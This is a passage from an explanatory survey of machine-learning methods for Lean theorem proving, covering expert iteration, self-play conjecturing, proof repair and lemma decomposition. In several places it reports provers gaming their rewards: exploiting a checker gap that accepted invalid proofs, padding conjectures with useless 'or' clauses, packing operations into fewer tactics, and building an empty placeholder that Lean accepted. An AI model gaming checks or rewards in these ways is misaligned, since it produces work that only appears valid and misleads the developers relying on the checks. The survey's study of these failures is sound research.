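|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, 32 | 55.9% → 57.1% | 17.2% → 18.6% |
| STP-Lean, 64 | 56.7% → 59.2% | 19.1% → 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, 32 | 54.9% → 56.3% | 16.8% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, 64 | 57.2% → 57.8% | 17.7% → 18.5% |

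These gains are small, and some are no larger than the variation between runs. They also include the effect of ordinary training on whole proofs. Kim and Yun report that scoring individual tactics worked better than training on whole proofs in most settings, but not all.

The effect is probably modest partly because legal but useless tactics, such as `use s` in the proof about even numbers, also earn d₁. The extra reward therefore encourages valid steps more than useful ones. Ideally, the credit for a step would depend on how much it changes the chance of completing the proof. Kim and Yun present their scores as approximating this, but Lean cannot calculate that chance.

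### Variety among the attempts

Extra attempts at a proof help little if they are all the same. In a representative NanoProof run, 32% of the states in the search got fewer different tactics than intended because the model generated duplicates. Kripner and Straka limited how many tactics could begin with the same token. This limit raised the score on miniF2F's validation set by two percentage points with only 16 simulations per search.

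Training on successes can reduce variety further, because it makes whatever already works more likely. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, while a trained version has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Training has raised pass@1 from 1% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model would solve almost all of the problems and the trained model only half.

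In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models find solutions more efficiently, without extending the range of problems they could solve.

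Two replies appeared the same year. Wen and colleagues objected that the mathematics tests checked only final answers. A base model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, which inflates its pass@k. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept an advantage over their base models. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given.

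Formal provers offer a cleaner test because Lean requires the whole proof to be valid, so the objection about lucky answers does not apply. Reaper-1's pass@32 rose from 62.3% to 79.9% during the loop, with up to 8,192 simulations per attempt. The fully trained model still solved 77.0% with 512 simulations, so giving the earlier version 16 times as much search did not make up the difference. This is good evidence that the loop did more than save a few attempts. It does not rule out the earlier version overtaking the trained one with many more attempts. The earlier version had also already learned to imitate human proofs, so it was not a base model in Yue and colleagues' sense.

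### Checks that accept the wrong thing

The loop treats whatever passes the check as a good example. Let e be the chance that the checking software accepts an invalid attempt. The share of stored attempts that are invalid is then

(1 − p) · e / [p + (1 − p) · e].

With e = 0.001, this share depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem:

| Chance of a valid proof per attempt | Invalid share of stored attempts |
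|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% |

So an error rate that does no noticeable harm on easy problems can ruin the data from the hardest ones, where new proofs are most valuable. The error rate can also grow, because the model trains on the invalid attempts and then produces more like them.

Kripner and Straka encountered this hazard while developing NanoProof. The program that passed tactics from the prover to Lean did not send every step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 invalid "proofs" of miniF2F validation problems that NanoProof found. Lean itself rejects an example that they print, so the fault lay in the connecting software. This is compatible with Breitner's observation that agents had not tried to exploit kernel bugs unless someone told them to, because a search that tries thousands of tactics and keeps what passes will find a gap even if it isn't designed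 to look for one.

An update to the connecting program closed the gap but made it reject some valid proofs with several branches. This error is less serious for training, since a false rejection only wastes an example. Kripner and Straka now check each new piece of a proof as the prover adds it, and run every finished proof through Lean separately.

Faulty statements cause a different problem. A proof of a badly translated theorem is still a valid proof of the statement as written, so the steps it teaches the model are valid, though they may be useless. If a translation error makes the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the shortest proof is to derive the contradiction. A model that trains on many such statements may learn to look for contradictions first. Trying to disprove the statement does not expose this error, because a theorem with contradictory hypotheses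 is true.

Even carefully reviewed collections contain faulty statements. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements, and an audit of the 100 statements in the test above found 14 that did not match their sources. Four of these were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. The project runs AlphaProof on new submissions to look for such errors. It also encourages contributors to include, with each new definition, simple facts that should hold if the definition is right.

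The reward can also be a poor measure of what developers want, even when both the statement and the proof are sound. Reaper-1 loses one point per tactic, however much work the tactic does. Between stages 4 and 5, the average number of tactics in a proof fell from 11.2 to 5.2, but the typical tactic's text length and running time both almost tripled. The model was increasingly packing several operations into one command. Some of this may be better organization, but the lower count overstates the improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could penalize running time or text length.

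## Generating one's own practice problems

A prover that trains only on its own successes eventually runs out of problems to learn from. It learns little from more practice on the ones it always solves, and it never solves the rest. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) illustrates this with a contest in which two provers attempt the same 100 library theorems and the one that proves more wins. Improvement stops once a prover can prove all 100. Adding Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, wouldn't help, because no small change to a prover will produce a proof of it and so it would never affect who wins. The paper therefore proposes making the invention of conjectures part of the game.

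A small collection of problems can still be useful for training for a while. According to Ju and Dong, the prover ABEL trained on only 244 statements during reinforcement learning and matched the best results of its time.

### What makes a problem useful

A new practice problem has to be well formed, which Lean can check immediately. It should be nontrivial, but the prover should be able to solve it at least sometimes. Practice on it should also make success on the target more likely.

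A few attempts show whether a problem is about the right difficulty. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes the training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to write proofs in ordinary language, the developers kept a problem only if the model solved it in one, two or three of four attempts. Another language model judged the proofs, and 9,597 problems passed this filter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of keeping a problem is

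1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

This is 87.5% for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 4% for one it solves 1% of the time. Like NanoProof's scheduler, the filter therefore saves computation but underrepresents the hardest problems.

Relevance is much harder to test, because nobody knows in advance what a proof of the target will need. Take this inequality for positive numbers x₁, …, xₙ:

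(x₁ + … + xₙ)(1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) ≥ n².

A prover might fail at every attempt because the number of variables is unknown. Three variants could lead up to it:

| Variant | Proof | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables: (x + y)(1/x + 1/y) ≥ 4 | The left side is 2 + x/y + y/x, and x/y + y/x ≥ 2 because (x − y)² ≥ 0 | Multiply out and look for a square |
| Three variables, with 9 on the right | Multiplying out gives 3 plus three pairs like x/y + y/x, each at least 2 | Use the same fact for every pair |
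| If A, B and x are positive and AB ≥ n², then (A + x)(B + 1/x) ≥ (n + 1)² | The left side is AB + 1 + A/x + Bx, and A/x + Bx ≥ 2√(AB) ≥ 2n | Add one variable at a time |

The last variant is the step needed for a proof by induction. If A is the sum of the first n variables and B is the sum of their reciprocals, this variant extends the inequality from n variables to n + 1.

Other variants would be useless. If every variable equals 1, both sides are n² and there is nothing to learn. Without the condition that the numbers are positive, the inequality is false, since 1 and −1 make the left side 0. A third kind of bad problem is harder to detect, such as "either the inequality holds for two variables, or x⁵ + 7y < 3". This is true, probably new and slightly harder than the two-variable case, but a solver learns nothing about the target from the extra clause.

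### Test-time reinforcement learning in AlphaProof

AlphaProof generates variants like these when ordinary search fails on a hard problem. This method, test-time reinforcement learning, applies the training loop described in the previous section to a single target:

1. A language model writes a large set of variants of the target.
2. A copy of the trained prover tries to prove or disprove the target and the variants.
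3. The copy trains on its successes.
4. The improved copy tries again, and the loop continues until it solves the target or runs out of time.

Chen and Jiang list simpler versions, generalizations, analogues in other fields and small automatic changes to the hypotheses. They give removing a condition as an example of simplification, but this makes a theorem stronger, so the new version may be harder to prove or even false. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) relays clearer examples from an interview with Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. AlphaProof might first try a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some bound.

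A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how a special case can help. It asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. If b = 1, the two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. The two cases agree only if a = 1. The full problem can be solved similarly, with ab + 1 in place of a + 1, and its answer is also a = b = 1. AlphaProof solved this problem, though it may not have used this variant.

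Practice on variants of a problem can raise the network's chance of solving it, whereas ordinary search leaves the network unchanged. Suppose each attempt at a target problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success. With 100,000 attempts, the prover has about a 10% chance of solving it. If the prover instead uses half of those attempts on variants, and this raises its chance per attempt to one in 10,000, at least one of the remaining 50,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. But if the practice doesn't help, its overall chance falls to about 5%.

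At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. One of the three it solved was the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the systems' combined score to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind reports that people translated the problems into formal language by hand and that the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

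The olympiad result does not show how much the variants contributed, because Google DeepMind's announcement does not compare it with the result of the same amount of search alone. Chen and Jiang write that this extra training often uncovers strategies that the general prover misses even after days of searching, but they give no measurements. They say the training takes several TPU-days per problem, far fewer than the 500 in the PutnamBench test.

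### A conjecturer and a prover that learn together

In AlphaProof, only the prover learns from the variants, but in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) the problem generator learns too. The same language model fills both roles. As the conjecturer, it writes statements related to theorems it has already proved. As the prover, it attempts these conjectures and an existing collection of problems, then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts.

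The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover can barely prove. This excludes trivial statements, which the prover proves too often, and false ones, which it never proves. As the prover improves, the conjecturer has to generate harder statements to meet the same standard. Starting from known theorems makes pointless conjectures less likely, but it does not guarantee that the conjectures will help with any particular unsolved problem.

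Dong and Ma built their system in response to the plateau in expert iteration, which they attribute to the scarcity of correct proofs. It proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of translated problems. The previous best result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%.

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with only the axioms of a subject and a network with random parameters. It has no human-written theorems or proofs to learn from. An untrained network would normally write gibberish, so when it writes a conjecture, the program restricts each choice to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. The same network then guides the search for a proof. Minimo aims for conjectures that are hard but provable. When a search misses its goal but proves something else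 along the way, the program stores that result as if it had been the goal and learns from it.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In all three, it learned to write harder true conjectures and to prove more of them. This shows the loop can start without human examples. But these are small formal domains, and conjectures that are hard for Minimo may not interest mathematicians.

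### When difficult conjectures stop helping

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier projects and found that the conjecturer can learn to earn rewards with useless problems. They started with 3,323 formal target problems and tried to solve as many as possible. Their system uses three copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as a conjecturer, a prover and a guide. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer writes an easier related problem. The prover makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem. The guide scores how relevant and clearly stated each new problem is.

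If the prover solves a share s of its attempts at a new problem, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × guide score.

The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A problem solved in two of eight attempts with a guide score of 0.8 has a reward of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Ignoring the guide score and the 30% rule, the average reward for a problem that the prover solves with probability p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about one quarter.

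Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to test what each contributed. The percentages below are the shares of target problems that each version would eventually solve, according to curves fitted to the results:

| Version | Target problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.1% | Similar to the targets in length and form |
| No guide | 65.5% | More of them solvable, but long and convoluted |
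| Guide removed and targets hidden from the conjecturer | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning | Many difficult problems that did not help |
| Conjecturer not trained | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than having no guide | A fixed range that the prover soon mastered |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 60% | None |

The version with hidden targets gives the strongest evidence that relevance matters. Its conjectures were well formed, hard and sometimes solvable, but practicing on them did not improve performance on the targets. So a conjecturer can pass every test based on Lean and a count of successful attempts and still generate problems that don't help with the targets.

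Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to add "or" clauses to its conclusions. More than 80% of its problems eventually had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Even so, the guide raised the fitted limit by only 1.6 percentage points, while the estimate for the full system shifted by 1.1 points when Bailey and colleagues left out part of the data. The full system was ahead throughout training, so the benefit is probably real, but showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more.

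Bailey and colleagues compare the untrained conjecturer to AlphaProof's method, which also uses a fixed model to write variants. Their result supports the idea that practice on variants helps, but suggests that a fixed model eventually stops producing useful ones. The result may not apply directly to AlphaProof, which uses tree search and a different conjecturer and focuses on one target at a time.

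The prover can also stop the conjecturer from learning. With a different training method, the prover's attempts became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. Almost no conjectures then earned a reward, and self-play gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The successful version trained the prover only on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, which helped keep those attempts varied.

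The full system eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. This is good evidence that generating its own problems can help a system solve new ones, although self-play had used 8 million attempts by then and ordinary reinforcement learning only 4 million. Bailey and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model also overtook the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. That comparison heavily favored the smaller model, which had trained on the same problems over 6.3 million attempts, while the larger one had only four attempts per problem, about 13,000 in total. These results count solved training problems, so they don't show how much the model improved at other mathematics.

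### Whether this is open-ended self-improvement

Bailey and colleagues write that "in principle, nothing bounds" the learning of self-play systems, but their own fitted curve levels off at about two-thirds of the targets. Some of the remaining third may be unprovable because of translation errors, and a larger model might get further. Still, the results are evidence of a higher plateau rather than unlimited improvement.

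A program could produce unlimited theorems by proving 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on, and the kernel would certify each one. The number of new theorems is therefore a poor measure of progress. Their difficulty is also a poor measure, because adding "or" clauses can make a dull theorem harder to prove.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats all theorems as points in a graph, with edges between neighbours. One kind of conjecturer takes a random step from a known theorem to a neighbour. The paper's first result assumes that there are infinitely many theorems and that the graph is sufficiently well connected. The second assumption is more demanding, because a prover has to reach important theorems through steps it can manage. Even in a well-connected graph, random steps may seldom reach interesting theorems. If one neighbour in 100 is worth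 proving, the chance of five worthwhile steps in a row is one in 10 billion.

Chess and Go programs also improved through self-play, but the comparison is misleading when it comes to generating problems. In those games, the rules define winning, and an opponent of equal strength automatically provides a suitable challenge. Mathematics has no similar rules for deciding which theorems are worthwhile, although it does have rules for what counts as a valid proof. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future work.

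People supplied much of the judgement that the systems lacked in these experiments. The olympiad's organizers chose AlphaProof's targets, and Dong and Ma's conjecturer started from existing theorems. Bailey and colleagues read many generated problems during a long trial run and revised the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. Minimo relied least on people, but it rewarded difficulty rather than mathematical interest.

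A system could instead judge a theorem by its later usefulness. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a language model can use theorems already in its prompt as lemmas when it tries to prove a conjecture. A program could count how often later proofs use each theorem. But this would still reward pointless theorems if they helped prove other pointless theorems.

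Bailey and colleagues suggest training the guide to favor practice problems that soon lead to a solution of their target problem. This would tie the reward to something the checker can confirm. It is probably the most promising of these ideas for a fixed list of hard problems, but it would not help a system decide which problems belong on the list.

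## Repairing a failed proof attempt

Expert iteration and self-made practice problems improve a model between attempts by changing its parameters. A system can also keep the model fixed and improve a single attempt. It gives the model its own failed draft along with Lean's error message, and the model writes a new version. If x is the theorem, a fresh attempt comes from p_θ(y | x), while a revision comes from

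p_θ(y′ | x, y, e),

where y is the failed draft and e is the message. The parameters θ are the same in both. The revision may still be much more likely to succeed, because the model has more information. But nothing carries over to the next theorem unless developers later train the model on the corrected proofs.

When general-purpose models use Lean as a tool, they draft a proof, check it, revise it and check it again. Working out what went wrong before each revision is the hard part, because Lean's error message points to the line that failed, and the real mistake may be somewhere else.

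### What an error message leaves out

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lean's diagnostics give the position of each error, along with either the failing tactic and its open goals or the expected and actual types. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In the earlier example of a 15-step proof, a model that chose correctly half the time at each step needed about 33,000 attempts on average. If 14 steps are already right and Lean identifies the wrong one, the same model needs about two.

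That assumes the plan behind the proof is sound, which an error message can't confirm. Suppose a model has to prove that x ≤ x² + 1 for every real number x, and decides to show first that x ≤ x²:

```lean
theorem le_square_add_one (x : ℝ) : x ≤ x ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h : x ≤ x ^ 2 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg x]
  linarith
```

The `have` line states a lemma called `h`. The tactics `nlinarith` and `linarith` prove inequalities by combining known facts, and the model has supplied the fact that x² is never negative. Lean finds nothing wrong with the last line, because `h` would indeed imply the theorem. It rejects the `nlinarith` line with a message like this one, slightly simplified:

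```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
x : ℝ
a : x ^ 2 < x
⊢ False
```

The tactic tried to prove the lemma x² ≥ x by assuming x² < x and deriving a contradiction. It failed because the lemma is false for x = ½, where x² is ¼. The lemma holds for every whole number, so testing it on 0, 1, 2 and 3 would not expose the mistake.

A local patch keeps the lemma and changes only its proof. The model could add more facts about squares or split the lemma into cases. No tactic can close the case between 0 and 1, although the split looks like progress because Lean accepts the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1.

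The revision that works drops the lemma. Since x² + 1 − x = (x − ½)² + ¾, one fact about a different square is enough:

```lean
theorem le_square_add_one (x : ℝ) : x ≤ x ^ 2 + 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]
```

If the model had tried to prove this true theorem with `linarith` alone, the error message would have begun with the same line as before, so that line does not distinguish a false claim from a true one that needs another fact. The open goal is more informative, because a model that looks for a number satisfying x² < x will soon find ½. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has an agent look for a counterexample before it tries to prove a lemma, and one lemma turned out to imply 1 ≤ 0.

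How often a failed tactic can be repaired depends heavily on the type of error. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) paired a small prover with a second model that tried once to correct each rejected tactic. This repair model came from *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), which reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of failed and corrected proofs repairs proofs better than larger open provers. In the experiment with the small prover, the repair model turned 6.2% of about 90,000 rejected tactics into valid steps, though a valid step is not necessarily useful. The rate was 14.6% for tactics that had made no progress, but only 1.8% for those with mismatched types.

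Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, found even lower repair rates for whole proofs of hard problems. Their model, trained to revise proofs, resolved the "linarith failed" error in only 0.07% of cases, although this was the most common error in the training data. It resolved errors from misnamed theorems in about 1% of cases. This difference would be expected if failed inequalities often come from a missing idea or a false claim.

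### Training a model to correct itself

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a specialised prover both to write proofs and to revise them. They first collected examples of corrected proofs, partly from the larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and trained their model to imitate them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half the tasks were to write a complete proof and half were to make the first correction to a failed one. They also turned unsolved goals from failed proofs into new practice problems. Because training made the model's attempts less varied, they averaged its parameters with those of an earlier version.

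In correction mode, each attempt consists of a draft and up to two revisions. Comparing 32 attempts in each mode slightly favors correction mode, because an attempt with corrections can use up to 40,000 tokens and an ordinary attempt only 30,000. The table therefore includes the maximum number of tokens per problem. The scores are the percentages of miniF2F problems solved by the versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

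| Mode | Attempts | Maximum tokens | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 32 | 0.96 million | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Fresh attempts | 64 | 1.92 million | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| Fresh attempts | 128 | 3.84 million | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| With corrections | 32 | 1.28 million | 86.7 | 90.4 |

Correction mode does about as well as fresh attempts that have three times its token limit. The actual token saving could be larger or smaller, because the comparison uses limits rather than measured use. On PutnamBench, corrections raised the number of problems solved with 32 attempts from 43 to 57.

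When Lin and colleagues allowed five revisions and a longer context, the model solved 92.7% of miniF2F on average with 32 attempts, slightly more than the 92.2% it solved with 8,192 fresh attempts. Performance fell significantly when they removed the error messages showing what Lean had rejected, and fell less when they kept the messages but removed the model's earlier reasoning. So the gain came at least partly from the error messages, not just from the chance to try again.

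### When revision beats starting again

Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and q the chance that a revision does. With n attempts, of which m are fresh, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

As Li and colleagues point out for a similar formula, revising is better than starting again only if a revision's probability of success, q, is greater than a fresh attempt's, p. With 64 attempts in total and q = 0.02, fresh attempts alone solve a hard problem (p = 0.001) 6% of the time, while five fresh attempts followed by 59 revisions solve it 70% of the time. On an easier problem (p = 0.1), fresh attempts alone almost always succeed, but the mixture succeeds only 82% of the time.

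The formula assumes that every draft is equally easy to repair. A draft that depends on a false lemma has q = 0 as long as the revisions keep the lemma. If all five drafts for the hard problem have this defect, the 59 revisions are wasted and the chance of success falls to 0.5%, far below the 6% from fresh attempts.

Li and colleagues compared four ways of using 64 attempts with the same trained model, which was based on Goedel-Prover-V2. They called a miniF2F problem "medium" if the original prover needed between 5 and 64 attempts to solve it, and "hard" if all 64 attempts failed.

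| Use of the attempts | Medium problems solved (of 26) | Hard problems solved (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts only | 20 | 4 |
| Repeated revision | 16 | 5 |
| Random mixture of both | 20 | 7 |
| Mixture guided by a learned estimate of promise | 22 | 10 |

Constant revision did worst on the medium problems, where a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance. The best results came from choosing which draft to revise and when to write a new one. These differences are only a few problems each, but the results on PutnamBench are much clearer. With 256 attempts per problem, the original prover solved 41 from scratch, while the model trained to revise solved 104 with the random mixture.

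The second run generated about half as many tokens, 476 million instead of 925 million, but its input was much longer because revision requires the model to read old drafts and messages. Counting input and output, the two runs used almost the same number of tokens, 986 million and 979 million. This is the best evidence here that revision can beat fresh attempts with about the same number of tokens, although the two models had different training. The training examples of revision included explanations from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extra training cannot fully explain the result, because a copy trained only on the prover's own direct proofs solved just 44.

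Smaller experiments also suggest that a system needs enough different drafts before it starts revising. In *Prover Agent* (2025), revising from 1 or 10 initial drafts did worse than writing fresh ones, even after 100 revisions. With 50 or 100 initial drafts, revision did better, while fresh attempts stopped helping after about 80. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that revision solved one Putnam problem in five rounds, while independent attempts did not solve it in ten.

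Deng and colleagues found that repairing failed tactics helped their prover solve more theorems but made it much slower. With eight candidate tactics at each step and no repairs, it solved 34.8% of 1,990 theorems and took an average of 201 seconds per theorem. Allowing one repair of each failed tactic raised the score to 38.7% and the time to 367 seconds. With five candidates and one repair, the prover took about as long as with eight candidates and no repairs, but its score was slightly lower, at 33.5%. Repair therefore helped when added to a wide choice of candidates, but it did not make up for having fewer of them. Allowing one repair gave at least 84% of the improvement gained by allowing three.

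A model that writes Lean proofs well may not be good at revising them over many rounds. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 30 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, solved 6 with 128 independent attempts and 11 with one draft and up to 20 revisions. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover trained only on short sequences of revisions, solved 3 with independent attempts and 2 with revisions. The difference of one problem means little, but the specialised prover clearly benefited much less than Gemini from repeated revision.

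### Dividing a proof into lemmas

When a model revises a long proof as a single text, a change in one place can break steps that worked. The model can instead write an outline in which the theorem follows from several lemmas, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them. After that, a failed attempt at one lemma doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

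Systems have used decomposition at different stages. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), a general-purpose model wrote proof outlines and a smaller prover filled in the gaps. The completed proofs became training data, so decomposition improved the model between attempts. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025) stores the lemmas it has proved so that later attempts at the same theorem can use them. Hilbert (2025) uses a general-purpose model for informal reasoning and a specialised prover for the Lean steps. When the prover fails on a lemma, the general-purpose model reasons about that lemma and recursively divides it into smaller ones.

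Some problems seem to need decomposition. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) reports that revision without decomposition had not solved a 2019 olympiad problem after 1,024 calls to the model. But recursion can waste effort. Kung and colleagues note that Hilbert may return to related subgoals and repeat much of the same work.

LEAP stores every goal in one graph. A goal may have several alternative outlines, and proving all the lemmas in one of them is enough to prove the goal. Outlines that need the same lemma share it, so LEAP has to prove it only once. After Lean accepts an outline, a language model reviews it and rejects it if the new lemmas don't make the problem easier.

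When Kung and colleagues removed lemma sharing, the number of solved problems fell from 25 to 22 on an easier set of 30, and from 17 to 12 on a harder one. They tested the reviewer on one difficult Putnam problem. The full system solved it within two attempts, but without the reviewer it failed all eight. In one failed attempt, the agent replaced some terms with their definitions to get a new lemma, then reversed the replacement to get a second lemma identical to the goal it had started from. Lean accepted both steps, since a statement follows from itself, and the agent kept repeating them until it ran out of budget.

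*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested a much simpler agent and found that revision after feedback helped most, followed by memory of earlier attempts. Searching the library for theorems helped less. Hilbert needed about a hundred times as many tokens to reach the simpler agent's best score.

### Projects with hundreds of lemmas

LeanMarathon applies the same loop to entire research papers. Its agents share a plan, a single file that contains each lemma in Lean, along with an explanation in ordinary language and a list of the lemmas it depends on. One agent writes the plan, and another compares the target theorems with the paper. Other agents each try to prove one lemma, and if they report that a lemma is false or unsuitable, a repair agent changes the plan. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the system formalized seven theorems from two papers, which required 258 proofs.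 It also found and repaired a gap in one of the published arguments.

An earlier version had worked on one of the papers for about twelve days and proved none of the four targets. The new version finished the paper in about three days. Zhang and colleagues attribute this success to two changes. The repair agent could now read the original proof; before, it had invented mathematics that was not in the paper. The proving agents now had to name an actual defect to reject a lemma, and could no longer object that its proof would be too long. Because both changes were made together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

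A system that keeps revising a failed proof can also produce something that passes the checks but is worthless. When LeanMarathon tried to formalize OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, Mathlib lacked most of the necessary number theory. The system created a placeholder object with none of the required mathematical content. Lean accepted it, but later steps needed the real object, and the run got stuck.

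The results in *AIPROVER* show a milder form of this problem. The system, AIProver, receives a theorem and proof in ordinary language and has to write both in Lean. Its developers improved both the language model and the program around it, which controls the prompts, the tools and when to stop. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote this program, and kept a record of rejected versions so that later ones could avoid their faults. The table shows the share of 771 problems on which at least one of four attempts succeeded:

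| Version | Lean accepts the file | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with Lean tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| With a hand-built program for the task | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| With the rewritten program | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| With further training of the model as well | 94.8% | 36.7% |

A file with unproved gaps can still pass in the middle column. The better programs tripled the share of files that Lean accepted but did not double the share of correct results. Jana and colleagues conclude that the program alone mostly fixed compilation, so they also trained the model. These figures do not isolate the value of remembering rejected programs.

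### Abandoning a plan

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 tasks that required programs with Lean proofs of their correctness. It solved 60.3% within 10 calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, it solved 20 within 20 calls and another 22 within the next 10.

Yao suggests that an agent may hold on to its first strategy, extending it for many turns before trying another. This fits the pattern, although the tasks may simply have needed about that many steps. Yao then built a system that could choose between continuing an existing line of work and starting a new one. It solved more tasks of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens, but the agent that worked without interruption still did better on the hardest ones, so changing plans too readily can also hurt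 performance. In LeanMarathon's longest run, the repair agent reopened one lemma in ten different rounds. It eventually reversed an earlier decision about how to organize that part of the proof, discarding four finished proofs, and the run then succeeded.

Lean's feedback locates the error in a failed proof, but revision also requires the surrounding program to record failed attempts and proved lemmas, and the model or a reviewer to recognize when a plan is hopeless. Even then, revision is worthwhile only where it achieves more than fresh attempts would with the same computation. So far, the clearest gains are on problems that fresh attempts rarely solve.

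## Iterating where no exact checker exists

Expert iteration and proof repair both depend on a check that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Legal arguments, medical diagnoses and economic forecasts have no such check, and neither do the prose proofs that mathematicians usually write. These methods will be limited to formal mathematics, software and a few similar fields if models can improve only where exact checking supplies the training signal, but they could reach much further if a less reliable check is good enough.

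The obvious substitute for a kernel is a judge, meaning here a language model that grades answers. Often it is the same model that wrote them. Training on its verdicts can help only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation–verification gap. If J is the share of answers that are right, then

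gap = J(answers weighted by the judge's verdicts) − J(all answers).

In the simplest case, the judge keeps some answers and discards the rest. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 10% to 50%, a gap of 40 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but a model that trains on the accepted answers still gets as many wrong examples as right ones. If only one answer in 1,000 is right to begin with, more than 99% of the accepted answers are wrong.

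What happens in later rounds depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. The table shows the share of right answers if each round of training reproduces exactly the mixture that the judge accepted:

| | Judge errs at random | Judge always errs on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 50% | 50% |
| After round 2 | 90% | 50% |
| After round 3 | 98.8% | 50% |

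The judge's random mistakes cancel out over repeated rounds. But if the judge is consistent, every answer that passed once will pass again, so the gap falls to zero while the remaining errors stay.

Song and colleagues found something close to the second pattern. They trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the models' own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, and the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds at every model size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not identify rare correct answers, so training made those answers less likely.

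The gap also depends on the task. A 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of factual questions correctly, and filtering changed that by less than 0.3 points, because checking an answer requires the same fact as giving it. The same model solved 9% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller models gained almost nothing on sudoku, so a model can be unable to check a solution even when checking is far easier than solving.

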